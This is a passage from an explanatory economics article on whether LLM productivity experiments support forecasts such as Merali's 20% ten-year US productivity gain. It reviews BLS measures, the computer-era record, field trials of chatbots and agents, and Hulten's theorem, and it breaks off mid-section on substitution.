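# From LLM experiments to a ten-year US productivity forecast: what the record of computers implies

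## The question and the US productivity record

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, computer code and analysis. Economists have run experiments comparing office workers who do a task with an LLM to others who do it without one, and those with an LLM usually finish much sooner. Some economists then use the time saved to forecast productivity for a whole country. The question is how much richer the United States would be in ten years if, for example, a consultant needed three hours for a report that used to take five.

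In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Yale economist Ali Merali estimates that LLMs could raise US productivity by roughly 20% over a decade. He gave short professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and found that each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. He then extended that trend and multiplied the expected gain on tasks that LLMs could affect by those tasks' share of the economy and by labour's share of costs. Other estimates vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, lists a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption would add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and another estimate of a rise of about 0.53% in total factor productivity over the whole ten years.

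Computers speed up office work, and US businesses began buying them in the 1950s. National productivity growth fell in the 1970s, stayed low for two decades, picked up for about nine years from the mid-1990s and then dropped back. Anyone who expects a large and prompt payoff from LLMs has to explain why LLMs would follow a different path from computers, or why the computer record supports the forecast.

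### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If an office that writes 100 reports in 200 hours later writes the same number in 160 hours, its output rises from 0.5 to 0.625 reports per hour. Productivity has risen by 25%, although the time per report has fallen by only 20%. Forecasters have to distinguish these two percentages because the gap between them grows quickly as more time is saved. A 50% cut in the time per report raises productivity by 100%.

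The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official US productivity figures. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines productivity as an index of real (inflation-adjusted) output divided by an index of the hours worked by all workers, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. The headline series covers only the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025. It excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households, so an LLM that saves time in a state school or a city planning office does not raise the headline number.

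Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. BLS weights the inputs by their shares of total cost. Suppose the same office keeps its hours constant, adds 15% to its computers and other equipment, and produces 10% more reports. Labour productivity is up 10%. If labour makes up 60% of costs and capital 40%, combined inputs are up 6% (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 15), and TFP is up about 4%. The remaining six points come from capital deepening, which means people produced more per hour because they had more equipment to work with.

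BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) applies the same split to 2025, when labour productivity grew 2.2%. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce contributed 0.4, and TFP contributed 0.8 (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). The distinction has some practical importance now because companies are spending heavily on data centres. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows labour productivity growing faster than TFP during the surge in AI investment, as one would expect if workers have better tools but the economy has not yet become more efficient overall. TFP is also the less certain of the two because nobody observes it directly. BLS computes it as the output growth that input growth does not explain, so, as the Congressional Research Service points out,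 every error in measuring labour or capital ends up in TFP.

### A higher level and a higher growth rate

A new tool can raise productivity once, or it can permanently raise the rate at which productivity grows. If output per hour worked starts at $100 and grows by 2% a year without the tool, it reaches $122 after ten years and $149 after twenty. If the tool adds 20% over the first ten years and nothing afterwards, output per hour reaches $146 after ten years and $178 after twenty. If the tool adds another 20% in the second decade, the figure after twenty years is $214.

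Output per hour is identical in the last two cases for the first ten years, so Merali's forecast, which covers one decade, is compatible with either. The difference between them matters greatly to a government planning pensions or debt over thirty years.

Whether a technology keeps adding to growth depends a good deal on how many uses it has and how long it keeps improving. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, it improves over time, and it leads people to make further inventions around it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) takes these criteria from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Electric power meets all three. It ran lamps, lifts and machine tools, kept getting cheaper for decades, and led factory owners to redesign their buildings. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives the steam engine and the internal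 combustion engine as further examples.

A forecaster can infer little about timing from the label, except that the payoff may be slow. Syverson notes that more than half of US manufacturing establishments still had no electricity in 1919, thirty years after alternating-current systems had become standard.

### Solow's remark and the spread of computers

By the 1980s many people took it for granted that computers were a technology of this kind, but the productivity figures were poor. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize later that year, reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the *New York Times*. They argued that a country could not live on services alone, because modern business services depend on the production of the goods they serve. In the review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) found that part of their argument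 convincing. He also wrote that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, even in Japan, and added, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Writers often quote only that last sentence. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, also quotes the sentence before it. Together, the two sentences make the broader point that the slowdown was international and so needed more than a purely American explanation. Economists now call the gap between the visible spread of computers and weak productivity growth the Solow paradox.

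In 1987 about one American worker in four used a computer, according to the New York Review of Books, and by the late 1990s one in two did. Businesses bought more computers because prices were falling fast. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that prices fell by more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996, while computers' share of real equipment investment rose from near zero to more than 27%. (Adjusting for inflation enlarges the share of a good whose price falls that fast.) Despite this investment, the computers Solow saw in 1987 were still a small part of the equipment American businesses owned. Syverson puts them at about 5% of US nonresidential equipment capital by the late 1980s, up from half that ten years earlier.

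Later revisions also raised the estimates of productivity growth. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares successive official estimates of labour productivity growth between 1989 and 1995. The estimated average was 0.89% a year in September 1996. By February 2000 it had risen to 1.40%, partly because the national accounts had begun to count software as investment, and by June 2026 it was 1.51%. Growth was still slow after these revisions, but much less so than it had appeared at the time.

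### Growth by era

The table sets the growth of US labour productivity in nonfarm business beside the spread of computing.

| Era | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 | First commercial computers from 1951; IBM's System/360 mainframes from the mid-1960s |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5 | Personal computers from the late 1970s, with IBM's model in 1981; a quarter of workers use a computer by 1987 |
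| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | Web and commercial internet spread; half of workers use a computer by the late 1990s |
| 2005–2019 | 1.4 | Smartphones and cloud computing |
| Since end of 2019 | 2.2 | ChatGPT launches in November 2022 |

All the growth rates rest on BLS data, but the data were published in different years, so a difference of one or two tenths of a percentage point between eras means little. The rate for 1947–1973 comes from BLS's *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, and the one for 1973–1995 from the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*. The rates for 1995–2004 and 2005–2019 are averages of the yearly figures in BLS's *Labor productivity growth*, with the 2019 figure taken from BLS's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. For the period since 2019, the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*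 (2026) gives the BLS estimate of 5 November 2026. Newer data still show slow growth late in the 1973–1995 era. The BLS index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, last updated in December 2025, implies growth of about 1.6% a year from 1987 to 1995.

Timing alone cannot show what computers caused. Mainframes arrived during the long post-war boom, when there were far too few of them to explain it, and personal computers spread during the slump. Computing and fast productivity growth coincided closely only after 1995, and even then growth was uneven. Annual growth in the BLS figures was 2.1% in 1996, peaked at 4.3% in 2002, after the crash in technology shares, and was down to 1.1% by 2006.

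People kept using computers after 2004, and the economy kept the higher level of output per hour it had reached, but growth returned to roughly its old rate. This is the pattern of a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over nine years. In 2004, output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been if it had grown at 1.5% a year since 1995.

### What 20% in ten years means per year

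A 20% rise over ten years is about 1.8% a year, since 1.20^(1/10) = 1.0184. Dividing 20 by 10 gives 2%, which is slightly too high because growth compounds.

The 1.8 points are in addition to the productivity growth that would have happened without LLMs. If the rest of the economy keeps up the 2.2% a year recorded since 2019, total growth would be about 4.1% a year. If it returns to the 1.5% that BLS reports for the 2007 to 2019 business cycle, the total would be about 3.4%. Both rates are higher than the rate for any era in the table. In the Economic Policy Institute's figures for each business cycle, only the cycle from late 1948 to mid-1953 reached 4.1%, and the fastest since then, from 1960 to 1969, averaged 3.05%.

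The speed-up of 1995 is a fairer comparison, because it is also a change in growth. Productivity growth rose by 1.6 points, from 1.5% to 3.1%, and the increase lasted nine years. Merali's figure requires an increase of 1.8 points for ten years. LLMs alone would therefore have to add a little more than all the causes of the 1995–2004 speed-up combined, including computers. The forecast is possible, since an acceleration of about that size has happened before, but only once in the past half-century.

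Read more strictly, the 20% is a gain in TFP. Merali calls it both a productivity gain and a GDP gain, but the arithmetic uses Hulten's theorem, which gives a change in TFP. BLS's *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, which uses an older name for TFP, shows it growing by 0.7% a year from 1981 to 1997 and by 1.7% a year from 1997 to 2005. The computer-era speed-up was about one percentage point a year, and the forecast would need nearly twice that. If TFP rose by 20%, labour productivity would probably rise by more, since firms tend to invest more when their capital becomes more productive.

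It is also unclear which rate of productivity growth to use as the baseline. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives growth of about 1.3% a year for 2013–2019 and 2.4% since 2022. The two rates differ by 1.1 points, more than half of the 1.8 points that the forecast attributes to LLMs. If LLMs have already contributed to growth since 2022, adding 1.8 points to the higher rate counts part of their effect twice.

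A forecaster who starts from an experiment has to check whether time saved on a short test carries over to ordinary jobs, and whether workers put the saved hours to productive use. The forecaster also needs to know how much of the economy's work resembles the test tasks, how much of that work firms would find worth handing over to AI, and whether the remaining work becomes a bottleneck. Reorganising a firm takes years and costs money that the statistics may not record as investment. The history of computers is a guide only to the extent that frontier AI spreads and improves in a similar way.

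## What the experiment behind the 20% forecast measured

The 20% forecast starts from a randomised trial, which Merali ran mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Applicants had to earn more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience in their field and pass a screening survey. Screening excluded about 90% of them, and nearly half of the rest had at least five years' experience. Merali randomly assigned each participant to work either without AI or with one of 13 LLMs of different sizes and release dates.

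Each participant did one of three tasks written for their profession. One of the managers' tasks was to compare three steel suppliers for a $50 million construction bid and recommend one in a 400- to 500-word memo. A data analyst might have to work out whether a new checkout page had increased an online grocer's sales, and a consultant might have to plan a skincare company's response to a viral video about one of its creams. The tasks took 26 minutes on average.

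Graders with more than five years' experience in the field marked the work out of 7. A grade of 2 or more earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned another $15. Merali measures productivity by pay per minute. Because the pay was per task, people who finished sooner earned more per minute.

### An 81% rise in pay per minute and a 6% cut in time

People with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute than people without it, according to Merali's main estimate. The table shows this alongside the other results. Its group averages are unadjusted, and its last column comes from regressions that adjust for profession and task.

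| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Change | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay per minute | $0.98 | $1.47 | +50% | +81% |
| Total pay per minute, with bonuses | $1.34 | $2.30 | +71% | +146% |
| Grade out of 7 | 3.61 | 4.17 | +16% | +18% |
| Minutes per task | 26.7 | 25.0 | −6% | −10% |

The gains in pay and grades are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The cut in average time is not significant, with or without the adjustment. The figures for pay and time also exclude work graded below 2, so they leave out the minutes that people in either group spent on failed reports.

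Average pay per minute can rise by a much larger percentage than average time falls. Suppose two people each write a report for $15, one in 10 minutes and the other in 50. They earn $1.50 and $0.30 a minute, an average of $0.90. With AI, the fast one takes 5 minutes and the slow one still takes 50. Their average pay rises to $1.65 a minute, a gain of 83%, while their combined time falls from 60 minutes to 55, or about 8%. Something similar seems to have happened in the trial. If everyone in the control group had taken 26.7 minutes, they would have earned 56 cents a minute, but they averaged 98 cents, so some must have finished very quickly.

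The right figure for a forecast depends on whether the fast finishers could keep up their pace all day. If they could, the average of individual rates is a fair measure of output per hour. But each person did only one task, and the data don't distinguish quick workers from people who did just enough to get paid. For a firm with a fixed number of reports to write, total hours matter more, and those fell by about 6%.

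The adjustment widens the gap further. Merali gets 81.3% by dividing an adjusted gain of $0.558 by the regression's constant, $0.686. The constant estimates the value for people without AI on whichever task serves as the reference. It is well below the control group's actual average of $0.982, and dividing by that average gives 57%.

The national estimate starts from the 81% figure. Merali uses it instead of the 146% gain in total pay to be conservative, but a forecaster could equally well start from the 50% figure or the 6% cut in time and get a much lower estimate.

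### Whether newer models saved more time

The forecast also depends on the estimated 8% cut in task time per year of model progress. The p-value is about 0.04, so if there were no trend, one at least this strong would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, of 0.5% to 15% a year. Over ten years, a cut of 0.5% a year would shorten a task by 5%, and a cut of 15% a year by 80%. The forecast extends the trend over those ten years, although the models in the trial came out over only about three.

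The treatment of the control group is a bigger problem. Merali dates each model by the number of months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the model's own release, and assigns zero months to people who had no AI. The regression behind the 8% has 473 observations, while the regressions on AI users alone have 316, so the yearly trend must include nearly 160 people without AI.

Suppose that every model cut task time by the same 15%. The control group would be plotted at month zero with long times, and the AI users at later months with shorter ones. A line fitted to all the points would slope downwards even though newer models were no better than older ones. The 8% a year therefore probably includes some of the benefit of having AI at all, which is already part of the 81%. It is hard to say how much, because Merali reports no trend by release date for AI users alone.

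The grades suggest it could be a lot. When the control group is counted as having zero months of model progress, grades on analytical tasks show a highly significant rise of nearly 0.4 points per year of progress. Among AI users alone, grades do not rise with the model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it.

Compute is also the only measure of progress that Merali tests against task time among AI users alone. A tenfold increase in compute went with a cut of about 6% in task time, but the p-value is about 0.31 and the confidence interval runs from a 16% cut to a 6% increase. The trial therefore doesn't clearly show that people with more powerful models finished sooner, though it could easily have missed a real difference because it spread only 316 people over 13 models.

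The same mixture of samples affects Merali's estimate that 56% of the yearly gain came from more compute and 44% from better algorithms. Merali estimated the compute effect from AI users alone, then subtracted it from a yearly trend that includes the control group to get the 44%. Some of the 44% may therefore be the effect of having a chatbot rather than of better algorithms.

### The limits of a text chatbot

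Four of the nine tasks, which Merali calls agentic, required participants to use other software or pull figures out of long documents. For one of them, managers had to produce a strategy document with a Gantt chart, a bar chart of the project's schedule. AI raised base pay by 83 cents a minute on the other five tasks but by only 18 cents on the agentic ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.48).

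The trial was not a good test of whether LLMs are poor at this kind of work. The participants' chat window handled only text, so they had to operate the spreadsheet themselves. Merali warns that this design may understate what AI could do on such tasks, and notes that AI companies were already selling models that were far better at using other software.

On the analytical tasks, participants without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7 and participants with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had graders mark answers that the models wrote alone, and the best models averaged above 6. Participants who used the most powerful models still scored about 4.3, no better than those who used much weaker ones, and would have earned more bonuses by submitting the model's own answer.

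Merali concludes that people can improve a mediocre draft but tend to make a very good one worse, bringing it closer to their own standard. Participants may also have given the chatbot a vaguer request than the full task description. The scores for models working alone are based on only 109 answers from 11 models. Still, a firm that let the model write the memo and had someone briefly check it might gain much more than Merali's participants did, if the checker caught the errors.

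The tasks were also short and well defined. Someone had already decided what the memo should cover, gathered the supplier prices and set the word limit. Merali points out that companies often work on projects lasting several days, and the trial provides no evidence about those.

### Earlier trials with chatbots and coding assistants

Other researchers had found both larger and smaller gains. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 444 college-educated professionals to write press releases and similar documents, and gave ChatGPT to some of them at random. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for the task by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The 40% is far more than the 6% in Merali's trial. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since a press release rarely needs a confidence interval or a search through two long economic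 reports.

The productivity gain also depends heavily on whether the task suits the model. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on tasks within its abilities, and graders rated their work 40% higher. Alex Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that on a task beyond those abilities, consultants with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers.

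Studies inside companies mostly show smaller gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software firm and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced workers gained 30% or more, while the most experienced gained very little. The firm introduced the assistant in stages rather than through a randomised trial, and the economists used the difference in timing to estimate its effect.

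One reason may be that experts take less of the AI's advice. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with support workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Workers in the bottom fifth by customer rating followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. The average gain in a call centre full of new recruits would therefore overstate the gain for a more experienced workforce.

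Programmers have taken part in more of these trials than most other professions. In one of the first, people with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished an assigned coding exercise 56% faster. Three later trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company covered nearly 5,000 developers doing their normal jobs. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). Imas adds that the share of successful software builds fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

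Faster work does not necessarily make a business more money, either. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. After five months, the researchers found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved, and those who had been doing badly got worse.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the results available by May 2025 and estimated an average productivity gain of 17%. They also found some evidence that experiments show larger effects than studies of AI use outside experiments. Imas suggests this might happen because people in a trial are often trained and prompted to use the tool on a task that suits it, while people at work have to discover when it helps.

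### The METR trials

The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. The developers brought 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

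Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to be wary of any estimate that depends on people judging their own time savings. The trial covered few people, all of them experts on the code they worked on, and used AI tools from the first half of 2025.

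METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents, LLM programs that carry out a series of steps themselves, such as opening files, editing code and running it. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would benefit most were often missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how much time to record. METR had also cut pay from $150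 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, gives an overall speed-up of 6%, with estimates from about 5% to 25% depending on the context. These results do not support using the 19% slowdown as a guide to newer tools. A fair comparison group also becomes harder to find as people come to depend more on AI.

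### Trials from 2026, including agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) described existing productivity research as covering only code-completion and chat tools. Evidence on agents has begun to appear since then, though some of it comes from older systems.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled standard queries while a worker watched and took over if necessary. Only 5.8% of chats were of a kind the agent could handle. These were 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Average length across all chats fell by 3.2%. Part of that reduction came from chats in which the agent took no part, apparently because workers could give them more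 attention.

The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and those were about 65% shorter than similar chats with a human worker. When the agent handed over a technical problem, the chat lasted 19% longer than if a person had handled it from the start. When it handed over a chat because the system had detected an annoyed customer, the chat lasted 41% longer. Wang and colleagues measured the length of the chat, not the worker's effort. A worker who only has to monitor a chat can do other things, so the labour saving may have been larger than 3.2%.

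In a trial of Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working designs for apps and websites, people who completed the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool. The trial, reported in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), gave 50 professional designers and 50 product managers three small design jobs, such as making a dark version of a screen. The managers accounted for most of the gain, and the designers on their own showed no significant overall saving. The 20% leaves out participants who did not finish, which could bias the estimate if the tool affected who gave up. All the authors work for Figma, which sells the tool.

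*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which developers at a company worked on six robotics tasks. On each task, two people used a coding agent and two worked without AI. On the first day, the developers with the agent took at least as long as the others on every task and finished only 3 of their 12 attempts within the time limit. On one task, both developers with the agent ran out of time at 30 minutes, while the two without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes. With so few people, one slow developer could change the result, but the test shows that a recent agent is not guaranteed to save time in specialised work.

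In the most favourable large study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The study was not a randomised trial, because engineers chose whether to use the agents. Those who did were already more active, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for such differences. The engineers also already had older AI coding tools, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those tools contributed.

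Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested whether the benefits of a chat assistant last once it is taken away. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem that took about 20 minutes. The assistant raised scores for people with more and less education, and closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Much of that gap returned in follow-up questions without AI, although people who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a less reassuring result among 52 software engineers learning a new programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant, and scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without it. If staff learn less while they use AI, a firm could later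 lose part of the time it saved early on.

### A checklist for reading a task-time gain

Anyone who wants to build a forecast on one of these results should ask the following questions first.

- Who did the work? Compare their experience with that of the workforce in the forecast, since novices usually gain more than experts. Check who refused to take part, and whether the result covers only people who finished.
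- Which task was it, and who chose it? Researchers may pick a task that suits the tool, and participants may hold back the tasks they least want to do without it. Find out how much of the job consists of similar tasks.
- How long did it take? Look for total working time, including checking, corrections and failed attempts. If the authors report output or pay per minute, look up the plain average time as well.
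- How good was the result? *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends graders who do not know which work involved AI, and the same marking criteria for both groups. Customer ratings and failed software builds can reveal problems that a count of finished tasks misses.
- What was the comparison? A gain over no AI is different from a gain over last year's AI. In online trials, people in the control group can easily open a free chatbot in another window, which makes the measured gain too small. For a claim that newer models save more time, compare users of new and old models, and leave out people who had no AI.

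## Turning a task gain into a national figure

A trial can measure how much faster a consultant finishes a memo. A national forecast also needs the share of the economy made up of similar work, and a rule for how much the whole economy gains when that work becomes cheaper. Merali takes both from an earlier and much lower forecast by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The rule is Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978.

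### Hulten's theorem

A small efficiency gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's size relative to GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write this as

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the efficiency of producer i and λᵢ is its sales divided by GDP. For small changes, "d log" simply means the percentage change. If hauliers' sales equal 5% of GDP and hauliers become 2% more efficient, TFP rises by 0.1%.

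A haulier that becomes 1% more efficient can make the same deliveries with 1% less labour, fuel and equipment. Other firms can use the resources this frees, and market prices show how much those are worth. To scale up the gain, a forecaster therefore needs to know only how big the activity is, and can ignore who supplies whom.

The theorem holds only if prices reflect what things are worth, which they do not when monopolies or badly designed taxes distort them. The resources freed by the gain must also be put to another use. In Baqaee and Farhi's model, the supply of labour is fixed and every market clears, so an analyst who saves two hours spends them on something else of equal value. If the analyst spends them waiting for a colleague's approval, the economy gains nothing.

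The result also describes the economy after everyone has adjusted. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, and long-run output falls by 2%.

Finally, the change has to be small. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of around 4% of GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to them would do equal damage. That may be about right for a 1% shock, but it is hard to believe for a 50% shock, because shoppers can go to another store while a factory has no substitute for electricity.

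### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He starts with an estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that 19.9% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks.

For the gain on each task, Acemoglu averages early results from customer support and professional writing, and gets a 27% saving in labour costs. AI does not make the office or the laptop any cheaper, so he multiplies the 27% by labour's share of costs, a little over half. The total cost of an affected task falls by about 14.4%. The national gain is then

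0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

That is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considers this too high, because the early trials used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. On harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no clear measure of success for a model to learn from. Allowing for such tasks lowers the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, the figure the Congressional Research Service lists.

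The 23% is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, and a firm that wants computer vision typically has to pay for a system built for one job. An LLM subscription costs far less to set up. A forecaster could reasonably choose a much higher feasibility share for LLMs, though there is no equally direct estimate to replace the 23%.

### From 0.66% to 19.9%

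Merali keeps the 19.9% of exposed tasks and uses a labour share of 0.57. The other inputs change. He drops the feasibility share, on the grounds that running an LLM costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. In place of the 27% he uses the 81% rise in pay per minute from his own trial. He then assumes that task times keep falling by 8% a year, and takes the fifth year as representative of the decade:

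1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

By year five, in other words, a worker with AI would be 2.751 times as productive as one without it, a boost of 175.1%. The national gain is

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9%.

The table moves from one forecast to the other, one change at a time. Every row except the last expresses the task gain as a cut in labour cost.

| Change | Calculation | National gain |
|---|---|---|
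| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 0.66% |
| Labour share of 0.57 | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.70% |
| Every exposed task is feasible | 0.199 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 3.1% |
| Workers become 81% more productive, so labour cost per task falls 45% | 0.199 × 0.448 × 0.57 | 5.1% |
| Models improve for five years, so labour cost per task falls 64% | 0.199 × 0.637 × 0.57 | 7.2% |
| The 175% boost replaces the 64% cost cut | 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 | 19.9% |

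Merali attributes the gap between the two forecasts to the higher productivity of current models and to their continued progress. Those two changes raise the estimate from 3.1% to 7.2%. Dropping the feasibility share has a larger proportional effect, multiplying the result by more than four. The largest increase in percentage points comes in the last row, which changes only how the gain is measured.

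### A 175% boost is a 64% cost cut

Suppose an analyst who used to write four reports a week can write 11 with AI. The analyst is now 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175%. If the firm still needs only four reports a week, it pays for 36% as much of the analyst's time, a saving of 64%. The saving can't exceed 100%, however good the AI becomes. The other seven reports add to national output only if somebody wants them.

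Whether a gain is measured as time saved or as output per hour makes little difference when the gain is small. Acemoglu's 27% is an average of time saved in the writing trial and output per hour in the customer-support study, but converting the customer-support figure to time saved would change the average by only about a percentage point. With a boost of 175%, using output per hour instead of time saved nearly triples the forecast.

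The value of the extra reports depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an economy shifts towards a kind of work that has become cheaper. At an elasticity of zero, firms need different kinds of work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1, they do more of the cheaper work, but its share of costs stays the same. Above 1, they do so much more of it that its share of costs rises.

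Economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at every price. Let w be the cost share of the affected work at the start, p its productivity as a multiple of the old level, and σ the elasticity. If competitive firms choose the cheapest mix of work, the national gain is

gain = [1 − w + w × p^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)) − 1.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes p^w − 1. In Merali's forecast, w is 0.199 × 0.57 = 0.113 and p is 2.751. The table shows the result for four elasticities. The third column restores Acemoglu's 23% feasibility share, which lowers w to 0.026. The last column assumes every exposed task is feasible and shows the exposed work's share of all costs after the gain. Before the gain, that share is 11.3%.

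| Elasticity of substitution | National gain | National gain if 23% is feasible | Exposed work's share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 26.0% |

The published 19.9% matches an elasticity of 2. This is exact, because at σ = 2 the formula reduces to w × (p − 1), the calculation Merali performs. (At zero elasticity the gain is 7.8% and not the 7.2% in the earlier table because a 7.2% fall in the cost of everything buys 7.8% more output.)

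With an elasticity of 2, firms would commission more than six times as many memos, analyses and similar pieces of work as before, and the labour that goes into them would rise from 11% to 26% of all costs. The 19.9% figure also follows if everyone keeps doing the same job for the same hours and each additional report is worth as much as the first. Merali defends neither assumption, and the trial cannot test them because participants got the same pay for a report whether or not anyone needed it.

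With Acemoglu's inputs, increasing the elasticity from 0 to 2 raises his estimate only from 0.66% to 0.77%. Hulten's theorem is a good approximation for a task gain as small as his, but not for one as large as Merali's.

### Year five and the gains already made

Merali uses the productivity boost in year five as the average for the decade. But a forecast of how much productivity will rise over ten years should compare the end of the decade with its beginning, so on this point his forecast is too low even by his own method. His trend implies that by year ten, workers with AI would be 4.17 times as productive as workers without it. His formula would then give a national gain of 36%. With an elasticity of 1 the gain would be 17.6%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it would be 12.7%.

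The starting point causes an error in the opposite direction. The 81% gain compares people with AI to people without it, but some US firms were already using LLMs when Merali published the forecast in December 2025. Whatever they had gained by then was already part of US output and cannot add to growth over the following decade.

At an elasticity of 1, the 17.6% combines a 7.0% gain from the AI in the trial with a further 9.9% from ten years of progress. A forecaster who thinks firms had already captured half of the 7.0% would subtract about 3.5 points. Merali's assumption is closer to firms having captured none of it.

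Both calculations use the trial's 81% and 8% as reported, although the two figures probably overlap. If a forecaster instead uses the 6% fall in average task time and assumes no further progress, the national gain is about 0.7%, even if every exposed task is feasible. This is close to Acemoglu's figure, although he applies a larger task gain to far fewer tasks.

### The case for low substitution

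Economists who expect modest gains usually argue that different kinds of work depend on each other. A construction firm that can compare steel suppliers in five minutes still has to get a building permit, pour the foundations and wait for the concrete to set. As the comparison gets cheaper, it makes up a smaller share of the firm's total cost, so further improvements to it matter less and less.

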